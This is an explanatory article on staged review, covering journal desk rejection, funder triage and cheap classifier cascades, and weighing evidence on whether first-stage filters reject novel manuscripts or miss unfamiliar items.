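# Do Cheap First-Stage Filters Reject Novel Work and Miss Novel Attacks Before Experts See Them?

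## How staged review works

Staged review is a way of handling more material than experts have time to examine. The *first stage* is a person or program that checks every item, using less time or computing power than a full review, and decides which items an expert will see. At a journal, this is usually an editor, who sorts manuscripts before any specialist reads them. Many research funders work in a similar way. Content platforms and AI developers run small classifiers (programs that sort inputs into categories) on posts or conversations and send a fraction to a human moderator or a larger model.

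Staged review saves effort because experts never see most items, but as a result nobody routinely learns which of those items deserved a look. The worry is greatest for *unfamiliar items*, which are unlike those the first-stage judge has learned from. An editor who knows one kind of paper well, or a classifier trained on last year's attacks, may judge similar items well and new ones badly. Whether this happens systematically is in dispute. The question is hard to settle because few studies measure how novel each item was, what the first stage did with it, and how it turned out later, all for the same set of items.

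### Why experts see only part of what comes in

UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's main public research funder, received 16,355 applications in 2017–18 and 29,927 in 2024–25, a rise of 83% (UKRI, 2025). The number of awards barely changed, from 5,522 to 5,667, so the award rate fell from 36% to 19%. UKRI's *Statistical Publication*, which runs to March 2026 and uses a revised counting method, shows that awards then fell from 7,606 in 2023–24 to 3,567 in 2025–26. The number of applications assessed also fell by about a third, so applicants did not cause this drop in awards. UKRI links it to its own decisions to commit less money up front. *The challenges of grant assessment reform* (Salmon, 2026) attributes the tighter competition partly to AI tools that make applications easier to write and partly to tighter finances.

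The growth is not limited to Britain. Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’* (2026) reports an analysis of 12 funders by the Research on Research Institute, in which applications rose by an average of 57% between 2022 and 2025. The share of applications that fell short of the quality threshold for further consideration dropped from 20% in 2018 to 5% in 2025, which matters more to a first stage than the increase in volume. A first stage that could once reject a fifth of applications as inadequate now has few easy rejections left, and rejecting any more means turning away applications that meet the standard.

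Journals face the same pressure, but on reviewers' time rather than money. *Is Growth Always Good News?* (Dahl, 2026) reports that ScholarOne, a platform many journals use to handle manuscripts, received 33% more submissions in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. Silverchair (2026), the platform's owner, found that editors now send an average of 4.5 invitations to secure one review, up from 2.3 in 2018. *Desk Rejection Decisions* (Künzli, von dem Knesebeck and colleagues, 2026) concludes that in public health, where scientists are increasingly reluctant to review, a great deal now depends on the editor who screens submissions.

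That editor screens manuscripts mainly by *desk rejection*, which means rejecting them without outside review. Dahl reports that desk rejections on ScholarOne grew by 72% between 2022 and 2025 while all decisions grew by 43%, and that desk rejections per acceptance rose from 1.69 to 2.49. Dahl treats the rate as a rough proxy for the quality of submissions. It could equally have risen because editors who couldn't find reviewers raised their standards, and we can't tell from rejection counts alone which explanation is right.

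One journal's figures illustrate the second explanation. Cyberpsychology's *Decisions and Reviews Statistics for 2025* (2026) records 780 submissions, 55% more than the year before. The editors sent 100 of them to outside reviewers, an increase of only 8%, and handled nearly all of the growth themselves. These growth rates imply that the share of submissions reaching a reviewer fell from about 18% to about 13% in one year.

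Manusights' *Desk Rejection Rate by Journal* (2026) collects published rates for 88 journals, ranging from 6.5% at *Geoscientific Model Development* to about 90% at the *American Journal of Public Health*, with a median of 50%. Manusights sells manuscript checks to authors, and its list includes only journals that choose to publish a rate, so the median describes only those journals. Definitions of desk rejection also vary. *Science* sent about 17% of submissions out for review between 2015 and 2020. The other 83% or so include papers that editors turned down after advice from a board of scientists, and summary rejections alone accounted for 28%.

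*The State of Development Journals 2026* (Development Impact, 2026) reports that 12 development economics journals, which together received 16,767 submissions, desk-rejected an average of 74%, before any referee read them. The journals accept about 40% of the papers that reach referees.

### Admission filters and alarm filters

An *admission filter* is a first stage that rejects some items and passes the rest to the expert. The classic example is the editor's desk at a journal. In *Checkability and the Editorial Gate*, Nikolić (2026) says that one editor typically decides quickly, often from the title, the abstract and a brief look at the rest, using criteria such as fit, likely interest and novelty that nobody has defined objectively. Nikolić criticizes the practice but grants that journals need some such triage because reviewers' time is scarce. Editors often cite lack of novelty when they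 reject a paper, so they are supposed to be selecting for the same new work they are accused of shutting out.

Funders are now building their own admission filters. From October 2026, UKRI is testing an initial triage in which its staff may reject applications without expert review. CRANE, a network of academics that distributes UKRI money, had already used an AI tool in one call to reject half of the proposals from cybersecurity researchers before any person had read them (Times Higher Education, *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm*, 2026). Applicants protested, and within two weeks CRANE promised to reassess every application (Times Higher Education, *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed*, 2026).

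An *alarm filter* works from the opposite default. It must flag an item for the expert to see it, and whatever it does not flag goes through unseen. Spam detection and fraud monitoring work this way, as do the classifiers that watch for misuse of AI systems. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Jev-LiteMAS*, built one for software in which several language models share a task. A cheap model checks each intermediate result. Results that pass go straight into the next step, and only flagged ones get a second review from a larger model. When the researchers planted errors, the cheap model flagged between 91% and 95% of the corrupted cases, and the rest went on without a second look. (They tested the first decision against known errors. They did not test whether unusual errors slipped through more often than ordinary ones.)

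When an admission filter rejects a good paper or an alarm filter misses a new attack, an expert who would have recognised it never sees it. The rejected author knows about the rejection, has a motive to report the mistake, and can complain or try another journal, as the applicants to CRANE did. An attacker whose message got through has every reason to keep quiet, so an alarm filter's mistakes may be discovered only through the damage they cause, if at all.

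### Recall, and why the first stage sets its limit

*Recall* is the share of the items an expert should see that the first stage sends on. If 100 submissions deserve an expert's attention and 86 get it, recall is 86%. The other 14, which the first stage wrongly held back, are *false negatives*. Sending on an item that didn't need an expert wastes time, but the expert can correct that mistake on reading the item. False negatives go uncorrected unless someone rechecks the discarded items.

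Most automatic first stages give each item a score and send it on if the score reaches a set *threshold*. A lower threshold means higher recall and more work for the expert. Editors rarely assign numbers, but they apply an implicit threshold, which has to rise when submissions increase and the number of reviewers doesn't.

The limit that this places on the whole process is a matter of multiplication. Suppose the first stage sends on a share *r*₁ of the deserving items, and the expert recognises a share *r*₂ of the deserving items that arrive. The recall of the two stages together is then

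*R* = *r*₁ × *r*₂,

and since *r*₂ cannot exceed 1, *R* cannot exceed *r*₁. A first stage with 60% recall in front of a flawless expert yields 60%. In front of an expert who recognises nine deserving items in ten, it yields 54%. Hiring better experts closes the gap between those two numbers and can do nothing about the missing 40%.

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *WebOverlay*, measured this limit on a problem with a checkable answer. They wanted to find web pages on which a pop-up or cookie banner covers the content. They had an accurate but fairly expensive model for the job, and they tried putting a cheaper detector in front of it. Such a chain, in which a cheap classifier decides which inputs a costlier one examines, is called a *cascade*. The test set held 2,364 pages, of which 420 had an overlay according to human annotators. As the researchers raised the cheap detector's threshold,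 the costlier model had fewer pages to examine and fewer overlays left to find:

| Threshold | Pages sent on | Overlays lost (of 420) | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 99% | 0 | 100% |
| 0.20 | 89% | 21 | 95% |
| 0.25 | 75% | 57 | 86% |
| 0.30 | 63% | 88 | 79% |
| 0.40 | 47% | 130 | 69% |
| 0.50 | 36% | 167 | 60% |

At its strictest setting, the detector passed on 36% of pages and 60% of the overlays, so about 167 of the 420 overlays never reached the stronger model. That was better than random selection, which would have kept about 36% of them. But the stronger model found 87% of the overlays when given every page, and it could not have found more than 60% after the detector's filtering. Huang and colleagues recommend running the stronger model on every page when a missed case matters, and using the cascade only at peak load.

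Their result is evidence only against weak gates. They write that a cascade is worthwhile when the first stage uses very few resources and also ranks items well, and the 91–95% that Wang and colleagues measured would be a far more tolerable ceiling. The study compared the first decision with the true answer and did not measure novelty.

Measuring recall also requires some agreement about which items deserve expert review. A person can check a pop-up by looking at the page, but the standard for research proposals is much less definite. In *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, Yusuf (2026) had six language models score 2,267 applications to two British research councils and compared their scores with those of human reviewers. The best model's scores correlated at 0.19 with those of an individual reviewer (1 would be perfect agreement, 0 none). That is weak, but the reviewers'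 scores correlated with each other at only 0.24. Yusuf suggests that such models could help pick out the weakest proposals for quick desk rejection. However, the comparison measures only how well the models agree with reviewers, whose blind spots they could share, and not how novel the proposals were or what became of the research.

### A worked example

Overall recall can be high even when recall for a small group of items is very poor. Suppose a first stage screens 1,000 items, 900 familiar and 100 unfamiliar, and a tenth of each group deserves expert review. Its recall is 90% on familiar items and 50% on unfamiliar ones, and it also passes on a fifth of the items that don't deserve review. These numbers are invented but not extreme.

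| | Familiar | Unfamiliar | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items received | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Deserving items | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Deserving items sent on | 81 | 5 | 86 |
| Other items sent on | 162 | 18 | 180 |
| Total the expert sees | 243 | 23 | 266 |
| Deserving items the expert never sees | 9 | 5 | 14 |

This first stage rejects half of the good unfamiliar items, even though it performs well by most ordinary standards. It cuts the expert's workload by almost three quarters, raises the share of items worth reading from a tenth to nearly a third, and passes 86% of all good items.

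A worse failure would also have been hard to notice. Even if the first stage had lost all ten of the deserving unfamiliar items, overall recall would have fallen only to 81%. Someone checking the 734 items it did hold back would find that fewer than 2% were deserving, and that most of those were familiar. The expert is no better placed to notice, because seeing five unfamiliar items among 86 good ones suggests that little new is happening in the field.

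The overlay study found a similar problem. Huang and colleagues also tested a commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which found 95% of all overlays but only 13 of the 22 on the longest pages. Those results overstated its accuracy, because the annotators had seen the model's verdicts before giving their own. On a fresh set that people labelled without any hints, the model found just 4 of 19 overlays in the group made up mostly of very long pages. The system had shrunk long screenshots until the banners were illegible, and recall on the longest pages recovered when the researchers supplied sharper crops. The model therefore had a good average but missed many overlays on a minority of pages. Those overlays were hard to see, but no test showed that they were unfamiliar.

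The example's result depends on the assumption of 50% recall on unfamiliar items. If recall on those items were also 90%, the first stage would lose only one of the ten, and there would be little to argue about. Researchers disagree about whether the true figure is lower than, the same as, or higher than recall on familiar items.

### What counts as novel

Researchers also have to measure how familiar each item is, which is treated as known in the example, and they have several ways to do it.

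One common way to measure a scientific paper's novelty uses its reference list. *A review on the novelty measurements of academic papers* (2025) explains that this method treats new work as a recombination of existing knowledge, so a paper counts as novel if its references pair journals that seldom appear together. Other methods use the text, checking for new words and phrases or for ideas that are far apart in meaning. Experts can also rate a paper's novelty or tag it as new. For language models, one measure is *perplexity*, which is how poorly a given model predicts a text. Familiar text has low perplexity. For classifiers, researchers can estimate how far an input is from the examples in the training data.

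Researchers who have compared these measures have often found that they disagree. *Measuring the Novelty of Biomedical Papers* (2026) introduces a text-based score that was higher for papers that experts had tagged as novel, while the older measure based on reference combinations matched the tags less well. *Beyond Pairwise Distance* (2026) found that the best measure depends on the test. Its own measure, which relies on a curated vocabulary of medical subjects, was better at identifying papers that experts had tagged as novel, while measures that look for new words and phrases were better at identifying papers that had led to a Nobel Prize. The paper sensibly suggests that this is because prize-winning work often introduces concepts that an established vocabulary does not yet include.

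Liu and Zhai (2026), in *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics*, give reasons for caution about using expert ratings to judge automatic measures of novelty. They took papers from ICLR, a machine-learning conference whose reviewers had scored novelty explicitly, and kept only those that reviewers agreed were very high or very low in novelty. Almost every automatic measure they tried had a correlation with the ratings of 0.18 or less in absolute value. One system reached 0.69 on technical novelty, but its scores also predicted which papers the conference had accepted, and the correlation disappeared when only accepted papers were considered. The system appears to have been picking up general quality, which was heavily confounded with the reviewers' novelty scores.

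Even measures of the same family can perform very differently on the same test. Liu and Zhai inserted a paper's claims into the earlier literature, either all in one earlier paper or spread over several, and checked whether the paper's novelty score fell further in the first case. A measure based on the distance to the nearest earlier paper passed 69% of the time, while one based on how crowded the paper's neighbourhood is passed 7% of the time.

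Liu and Zhai start from the principle that a paper is novel only relative to some body of earlier work, and measures of novelty differ in which body they use. Reference combinations compare a paper with the published literature, perplexity compares it with the text one language model was trained on, and an expert's rating compares it with what that expert has read. If a manuscript joins two fields for the first time but is written in ordinary prose, it can therefore be highly novel by its reference list and very familiar by its perplexity.

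## The view that the first stage rejects novel work

Many scientists believe that journals reject some of their most original submissions before any specialist has read them. They say the first stage rejects unfamiliar work more often than familiar work of equal merit, and they attribute this to the conditions in which the first reader has to decide, not to random mistakes alone.

### Why a hurried reader might prefer the familiar

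Editors have little time for each manuscript. In *Common reasons for not accepting manuscripts for further processing*, Jawaid and Jawaid (2019) write that at the Pakistan Journal of Medical Sciences they usually decide after reading the abstract, and go through the full text only in a few selected cases. Between 70% and 80% of submissions go no further. An abstract may be enough to show the merit of a well-run trial of a known kind, but a paper that borrows its method from another field may make sense only to someone who follows the whole argument, which editors rarely do at this stage.

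Editors also can't be specialists in everything they receive. In *Reconsidering editorial consideration*, Berlin (2023) argues that they seldom assess methods or conclusions before review, since reviewers do that later, so most early rejections must rest on subjective criteria such as novelty, timeliness and likely readership. Berlin adds that many journals have a narrow idea of novelty. A negative result that overturns a popular hypothesis is also new, for example, but Berlin expects it to have a much harder time. Editors could therefore sincerely want new work and still reject it because they recognise only the kinds of novelty that have succeeded before.

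Berlin also describes a "dimming effect", in which papers from unpopular fields struggle to get into leading journals, so groups in those fields win less funding, attract fewer good students and produce less. If this is right, early rejections also make a field's later work less familiar.

People who hold this view cite many individual cases. Berlin gives the example of a paper by the biochemist Virginijus Šikšnys, which the editors of *Cell* rejected without review. Berlin describes it as the first to apply CRISPR, a bacterial defence system, to genome editing. Campanario and Acedo looked for such cases by surveying 815 authors of highly cited articles, according to a PLOS blog post. Of the 132 who replied, only 47 said they had had no trouble with referees, editors or other scientists. The most common difficulties were rejection of the manuscript, and scepticism, ignorance and incomprehension.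 But authors with a grievance had more reason to reply, and the survey had no comparison group. Authors of rarely cited papers might well report just as much rejection.

A more systematic argument is that editors can see when they have sent out a weak paper but get no feedback when they reject a good one. Künzli and colleagues report that fewer than 5% of scientists now accept an invitation to review for the International Journal of Public Health, and that the journal typically approaches 20 to 40 people to secure two reviews. If the paper then fails, the editor sees that this effort achieved little. Nikolić notes that desk rejections usually come with no substantive reasons, no outside check and no right of appeal, and concedes that the fate of excluded work is inherently hard to observe.

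Künzli and colleagues give an example of where these incentives lead at the journal they run. Its three co-editors-in-chief independently screened the same 30 submissions and rejected 47%, 80% and 60% of them. All three agreed on only 43% of the manuscripts, compared with the roughly 27% expected if they had decided at random with those rejection rates. Much of the disagreement came from the different weight they gave to "soft" criteria, such as novelty and originality. After hearing second opinions, they reconsidered some of the manuscripts and reached unanimity on seven more, five of them rejections, which raised full agreement to 67%.

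The journal now routinely seeks a second opinion on manuscripts that an editor wants to send to review, but an editor can still desk-reject a manuscript alone. The reform can therefore keep weak papers from reaching reviewers, but it does not prevent mistaken desk rejections of good ones.

The trial recorded first decisions but didn't measure the manuscripts' novelty or later success, so it shows inconsistency, not bias against novel work. To argue for bias, proponents of the view add that an unsure editor looks for features shared with papers that did well in the past, such as a prestigious affiliation or a popular topic.

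Some evidence supports this step. *Manuscript Characteristics Associated With Editorial Review and Peer Review Outcomes*, by LaBerge, Zhang and colleagues, analysed 110,303 submissions to *Science* and *Science Advances*. Success was associated with institutional prestige, team size, topic and country, and a statistical breakdown attributed these associations mainly to the editor's influence. The journals accepted 11.6% of papers from the most prestigious institutions and 3.4% from the least prestigious, according to the University of Vermont, where Zhang works. But the researchers could not assess the manuscripts, and Zhang says they don't know how much of the gap reflects the novelty and quality of the work and how much reflects the authors' status. Even if editors rely on status, this harms novel work in particular only if such work comes disproportionately from lower-status authors.

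### The fourteen most cited papers

The best-known evidence for the view comes from Kyle Siler, Kirby Lee and Lisa Bero, who had access to records of rejected manuscripts, which journals rarely release. Their study covered 1,008 manuscripts submitted to *Annals of Internal Medicine*, the *British Medical Journal* (*BMJ*) and *The Lancet* in 2003 and 2004. According to the news report *Peer review could reject breakthrough manuscripts, study shows* (2014), the three journals accepted 62 manuscripts and rejected 946. In all, 808 of the 1,008 were eventually published in some journal, and the researchers counted each one's citations.

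On average the editors judged well. Papers they desk-rejected drew fewer citations than papers rejected after review, and rejected papers drew fewer than accepted ones. But the journals had rejected all of the 14 most cited papers, roughly the top 2%, and had desk-rejected 12 of them. EASE's *Peer review effectiveness* (2016), a digest for science editors, repeats the study's warning that methods that raise the average quality of published science may also raise the risk of rejecting unconventional or outstanding work.

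The 12 desk rejections out of 14 should be compared with the number expected from a random draw of submissions. *Does peer review fail to spot outstanding research?*, a statistics blog post by Statsguy, makes this point about acceptances. The journals accepted only 6.2% of submissions, so if the 14 papers had faced the same odds as the others, there was about a 40% chance that all 14 would be rejected.

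The same test works for desk rejections, although accounts of the study disagree on the total. Physics Today's *Journal rejection doesn’t imply lack of article importance* (2014) puts the number of desk-rejected manuscripts at 722, while other coverage has 772, counting those that at least one of the three journals desk-rejected. The conclusion is much the same with either number:

| Outcome for the 14 papers | Rate in the comparison group | Expected by chance | Observed | Probability of a result at least this extreme |
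|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 62 of 1,008 submitted (6.2%) | 0.9 | 0 | 41% |
| Accepted | 62 of 808 published (7.7%) | 1.1 | 0 | 33% |
| Desk-rejected | 722 of 1,008 submitted (72%) | 10.0 | 12 | 19% |
| Desk-rejected | 772 of 1,008 submitted (77%) | 10.7 | 12 | 33% |

The published papers are the fairer comparison group, since an unpublished manuscript has little chance of becoming one of the most cited. Using only published papers could lower the number of desk rejections expected among the 14, because editors may have desk-rejected a disproportionate share of the unpublished manuscripts. In the most extreme case, all 200 unpublished manuscripts were desk rejections. Subtracting these from the lower total of 722 leaves 522 desk rejections among 808 published papers, or 65%. At that rate, about nine of the 14 would be desk rejections by chance, and 12 or more would be about 8% of the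 time. Even then, the excess is too small to show that editors were singling out the best papers.

This doesn't excuse the editors, because their job is to do better than chance. If they had recognised future top papers well enough to send them to review at twice the ordinary rate, or about half the time, the probability that two or fewer of the 14 would escape desk rejection would have been about 1%. The study is therefore fairly good evidence that these editors could not recognise the papers that would become most cited, but poor evidence that they were biased against them. Both inferences are a little weaker than the percentages suggest because, as Statsguy notes, the focus on the top 14 came after the results were in.

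Another objection is that citations do not measure novelty. Siler, Lee and Bero knew each paper's first decision and later outcome, but had no measure of how unfamiliar it had looked to the editor. Physics Today lists their possible explanations for the rejected top papers. One is that leading journals are more prone to reject unconventional research, but another is that a high citation count need not mean an article is important. A paper can gather thousands of citations because it describes a useful method or summarises a busy field.

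(Statsguy also suspects an error in the data, because even the least cited group averaged 69.8 citations per paper while *The Lancet*'s impact factor was 39.2. That suspicion looks misplaced. An impact factor covers citations from a single year, and the study's papers had had most of a decade to collect theirs.)

### The editors' reply

Theodora Bloom, executive editor of the *BMJ*, responded to the study the week it appeared. Bloom (2014) explains in *Peer review and gatekeeping* that the journal's research editors look for work that could affect clinical practice and interest a broad readership, not for papers that will attract citations. An excellent laboratory study may belong in another journal, and all 14 of the top papers were published. Bloom also separates two jobs often lumped together as peer review: judging whether a study was properly done, which requires specialists, and judging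 whether it would interest a journal's readers, which editors do routinely.

This is a fair defence of any particular rejection, but it is harder to assess as a defence of the whole system, because relevance to readers is one of the criteria that nobody has defined. If the editor's opinion settles whether a paper is relevant, no desk rejection could count as a mistake. Bloom does not go that far, and accepts that editors will take note of the finding and that its meaning is uncertain without a close look at the individual papers.

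Evidence from larger studies is more favorable to editors. Paine and Fox (2018), in *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact*, asked researchers who had published in 146 ecology journals where they had submitted their work before it was published, and obtained 10,580 usable histories. They defined a high-impact paper as one in the top tenth of its journal by citations. Editors were only 23% as likely to desk-reject an eventual high-impact paper as a run-of-the-mill one. For rejection after peer review, the figure was 41%, so the first stage separated the two groups more sharply than the second. Only 3.8% of rejected papers later received more citations than the median article in the journal that rejected them.

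These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that desk editors generally can't recognize quality, but they don't contradict what happened at the three medical journals. The median journal in the ecology survey rejected about 16% of submissions, so most of these editors were removing the weakest papers rather than choosing a handful of the best. Authors' answers also understated rejections. At the five journals where Paine and Fox could check, the answers implied rates between 58% and 71% of the true ones. The top tenth of papers at an ordinary journal is also much easier to identify than the top 2% of everything sent to *The Lancet* and its rivals. Neither Paine and Fox nor Siler, Lee and Bero measured novelty. Both studies compared decisions with citations.

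Figures from one intensive-care journal seem to support desk rejection even more strongly. *Outcome of Manuscripts Rejected From Intensive Care Medicine* traces 485 rejected papers that were later published, all but 17 of which editors had rejected without review. Only 13 of these papers, or 2.6%, received more than five citations between January 2014 and January 2015, compared with 73% of the articles the journal published in 2013. Part of this gap must come from the journal's prestige and from timing, since the rejected papers appeared an average of seven months after rejection. A one-year citation count may also be the wrong test for novel work, which tends to gain recognition slowly.

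### Where novel papers end up

Jian Wang, Reinhilde Veugelers and Paula Stephan studied that slow recognition directly, using 773,311 research articles from 2001 in all disciplines. They measured novelty by looking for new combinations of existing knowledge, and classed 11% of the articles as novel. NBER summarises the results in *Bias against Novelty in Science* (2016). Novel papers were less likely to appear in journals with high impact factors, and often received few citations for a long time. But they were eventually much more likely to be among the top 1% by citations, and much of their influence came from outside their own field.

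We would expect this pattern if the first stage rejects novel work. Leading journals miss papers whose value takes years to emerge, and an editor who judges papers by their likely interest within the field would struggle to see that value. Because novel papers are slow to gain recognition, an editor who checks on the rejected papers after two or three years will also find that most of the novel ones look like correct rejections.

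The study measures novelty and later outcomes but has no data on submissions, so it can't show why a novel paper appeared in a less prominent journal. An editor at a leading journal may have desk-rejected it, referees there may have disliked it, or its authors may never have submitted it there. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan partly blame peer evaluators, who they believe are often too cautious about unusual work, and warn that reviewers drawn only from within the discipline may miss the full value of such work. Their criticism applies to experts at least as much as to the people who decide what experts see.

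Novel papers are more likely to become top papers, but most of the top papers that elite journals desk-rejected in the medical study were probably not novel by the other study's definition. If 11% of papers are novel, and a novel paper is twice as likely as any other to reach the top, then novel papers make up about a fifth of the top group, or three of the medical study's 14 top papers. If it is three times as likely, they make up about four. The medical study's desk rejections are therefore little evidence of how editors treat novel papers.

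Liang, Mao and Li, in *Higher Novelty, Longer Handling Process?*, come a little closer to the decision itself. They examined over 700,000 biomedical articles published between 2001 and 2014, and used citation networks to measure novelty as how far each article disrupted existing knowledge. (Such measures usually depend on whether later papers cite an article without also citing the older work it built on, so they reflect what happened after publication.) As the novelty score rose from −0.1 to 0.1, the predicted time from submission to acceptance rose from 100 to 137 days. Papers by prestigious authors were generally accepted faster, but this advantage shrank as novelty increased. Liang and colleagues suggest that reviewers rely on an author's reputation when the claims are safe, and read more carefully when a paper challenges what they believe.

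A five-week delay harms a novel paper, but every article in the sample had passed desk review and been accepted. The extra time could have gone on finding willing reviewers, slower reports or more rounds of revision, all of which come after the first stage. Liang and colleagues note that top journals may reject quickly to cope with excessive submissions, and those rejections are missing from their data. Handling times for accepted papers would look the same even if editors had desk-rejected every very unusual manuscript within a day.

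### What editors discuss at the desk

It is hard to infer an editor's reasoning from what later happens to a paper, because other explanations could also fit. In *Why do papers get desk rejected?* (2025), Ruishi Chen, a student in education data science at Stanford, instead followed editors' discussions of submissions at an elite life-sciences journal. The editors desk-rejected 60–70% of manuscripts each year. Papers from English-speaking countries and from higher-status authors were more likely to pass, even though the editors were trying to counteract such biases. This is consistent with the prestige gap at *Science* and with the idea that first readers rely on signs of past success.

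The result on novelty fits the view less well. Manuscripts were more likely to go on to review when the editors' discussion focused on novelty and accuracy, whereas one would expect the opposite if editors shied away from new work.

How much this counts against the view depends on why editors discussed novelty. Editors who already like a paper may bring up its novelty to persuade their colleagues, in which case the discussion doesn't explain their judgement. Most of the 60–70% may have attracted little discussion, and an unfamiliar paper might fail because no editor saw anything in it to discuss. Chen's study links what editors said to what they decided, but it doesn't measure how novel the manuscripts were or track what became of the rejected ones, so it can't rule out that editors value novelty but often fail to recognise it. Still, it is evidence that editors at this stage don't simply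 dislike new ideas. *Is novel research worth doing?*, a study of peer review at 49 journals, also found that editors favoured more novel submissions, particularly at *Cell*, the journal that rejected Šikšnys's paper.

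## The view that the first stage is neutral or favours novelty

Other researchers think editors treat unfamiliar manuscripts no worse than familiar ones, and may even prefer them. They regard the stories about journals rejecting famous papers as a biased sample. *Nature* did reject Enrico Fermi's work on the weak interaction as "too removed from reality", but people retell a rejection only if the paper later succeeds, and hardly anyone collects the cases in which an editor saw something new and sent it straight to reviewers.

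A review process with no bias on average can still produce many of these stories about reviewers failing to recognise influential work. The machine-learning conference ICLR provides an example, because it publishes scores and decisions for rejected papers as well as accepted ones. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Huang, 2026) used citations among 36,113 submissions to estimate how far individual papers had redirected later research. Reviewers' scores had almost no correlation with this estimate (0.005 at most), and accepted and rejected papers had indistinguishable averages. Yet 1,119 papers were in the top tenth on this measure despite weak or divided reviews, and ICLR had rejected 84% of them, or more than 900 papers.

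These decisions came after full expert review rather than from a first-stage filter, and Huang measured papers' later influence, not how unfamiliar they looked when submitted. The neutral result also does the reviewers little credit, since it means they couldn't tell which papers would change the field.

### How to read novelty off a reference list

To get beyond anecdotes, researchers need novelty scores for rejected manuscripts as well as accepted ones. *Is novel research worth doing?* (2022), by Misha Teplitskiy, Hao Peng, Andrea Blasco and Karim Lakhani, comes closest to providing this. It draws on review files provided by two publishers and covers 20,538 manuscripts submitted between 2013 and 2018 to *Cell* and its sister journal *Cell Reports*, and 6,785 submitted in 2018 to 47 physical-science journals from the Institute of Physics (IOP).

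The team scored each manuscript by the combinations of journals in its reference list. For every pair of journals, they counted how many papers published that year cited both. They then worked out how often the pair would occur by chance, by having a computer reshuffle the citations at random ten times while each journal kept its total number of citations given and received. The *z-score* of the pair is

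*z* = (observed count − average count by chance) ÷ standard deviation of the chance counts.

A negative score means that scientists cite the two journals together less often than chance would predict. Suppose the reshuffling pairs a cell-biology journal with an economics journal 200 times on average, with a standard deviation of 20. If real papers pair them 100 times, the score is −5. If two cell-biology journals had the same average and standard deviation but real papers paired them 1,000 times, their score would be +40.

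A manuscript that cites ten journals contains 45 journal pairs, each with a z-score. Its *novelty* depends on the 10th percentile of these scores, which reflects its most unusual combinations. Its *conventionality* is the median, which reflects how ordinary most of its references are. The team converted both into rankings from 0 to 100 and reversed the novelty ranking so that a high number means high novelty. A manuscript can score high on both if it has a few very unusual pairs in an otherwise standard reference list.

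### From the desk to the final decision

Teplitskiy and colleagues divided the manuscripts into fifths by novelty and compared the top fifth with the bottom, controlling for features such as the numbers of authors and references. Across all the journals, editors sent the most novel fifth to outside reviewers 5.6 percentage points more often than the least novel fifth. At *Cell* the difference was 14.5 points. At the physics journals it was 4 points, which is too small to distinguish from chance in a sample of that size.

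The outside reviewers' recommendations were not strongly linked to novelty in the combined data, although reviewers for the physics journals were 5.8 points more likely to recommend the most novel manuscripts than the least novel. The editors again leaned towards novelty when they made the final decision. Among manuscripts with equally enthusiastic reviews, they accepted the most novel 7 points more often than the least novel, and at *Cell* the difference was 18.1 points.

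The preference for novelty therefore came mainly from the editors, who run the first stage, and much less from the specialists. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that readers with less expertise tend to favour familiar work.

Teplitskiy and colleagues also checked some of the usual explanations for why journals might reject novel work. Reviewers disagreed about novel manuscripts no more than about others, which doesn't support the explanation that novel papers divide reviewers and selective journals want consensus. The team also used citations to check whether novel work is worse on average, which would make a penalty for low quality look like a penalty for novelty. Novel papers drew slightly more citations in their first year. In the smaller group with five years of citations they drew fewer, but that result changed with the choice of control variables.

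### Novel work in familiar surroundings

Conventionality helped even more than novelty. Across all the journals, editors sent out manuscripts in the most conventional fifth 14.6 points more often than those in the least conventional. At *Cell* the pattern reversed, and the most conventional were 10.2 points less likely to go out. The statistical model treats the two effects as separate and additive, so adding them gives the predicted advantage for each type of manuscript over one in the bottom fifth on both measures:

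| Manuscript | All journals | *Cell* |
|---|---|---|
| High novelty, high conventionality | +20.2 points | +4.3 points |
| High novelty, low conventionality | +5.6 points | +14.5 points |
| Low novelty, high conventionality | +14.6 points | −10.2 points |
| Low novelty, low conventionality | 0 | 0 |

Across the journals, manuscripts that made a new connection in a familiar setting were the most likely to reach reviewers. A manuscript that was novel throughout was 9 percentage points less likely to reach them than a conventional one with nothing unusual in it, although at *Cell* it was almost 25 points more likely. The manuscripts least like anything an editor has seen are presumably novel throughout, so the combined result is less reassuring than the headline finding about novelty.

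These sums are approximate. The team did not test whether novelty and conventionality reinforce each other, because the sample was too small for a reliable estimate. The two scores also correlate strongly, so highly novel manuscripts tend to be unconventional, and the favoured combination is probably uncommon.

The model also holds constant a manuscript's citation breadth, which is the number of different journals it cites relative to the length of its reference list. Novel manuscripts tend to have greater breadth (the correlation is 0.50), and editors were less likely to send manuscripts with greater breadth out for review. At *Cell*, one standard deviation more breadth went with an 8.4-point lower chance of review. If the correlation between novelty and breadth is the same at *Cell*, breadth would lower the chance of review by about 12 points for a typical manuscript in the most novel fifth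 compared with one in the least novel fifth. That would cancel most of the 14.5-point advantage, although the *Cell* editors' preference for unconventional work would restore some of it.

A later study of IOP journals suggests that the effect of novelty also depends on where in the manuscript it appears. In *Evaluating interdisciplinary research*, Xiang, Romero and Teplitskiy (2025) analysed 128,950 submissions to 62 journals and measured the range of disciplines separately in each manuscript's references and in its title and abstract. An increase of one standard deviation was associated with a 0.9-point higher chance of acceptance for the references, but a 1.2-point lower chance for the title and abstract. Both effects are small, and the negative one disappeared when the references were equally wide-ranging or when the publisher classed the journal as interdisciplinary.

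Interdisciplinarity isn't the same as novelty, but Xiang and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.887 between the journal-pair measure and a standard index of interdisciplinarity in references. The finding that editors like novelty may therefore concern only a paper's references. An editor in a hurry starts with the title and abstract, where Xiang and colleagues found the penalty. They didn't separate desk decisions from later ones, but the penalty was larger in final decisions than in reviewers' recommendations (1.2 points against 0.4), so editors may have contributed to it.

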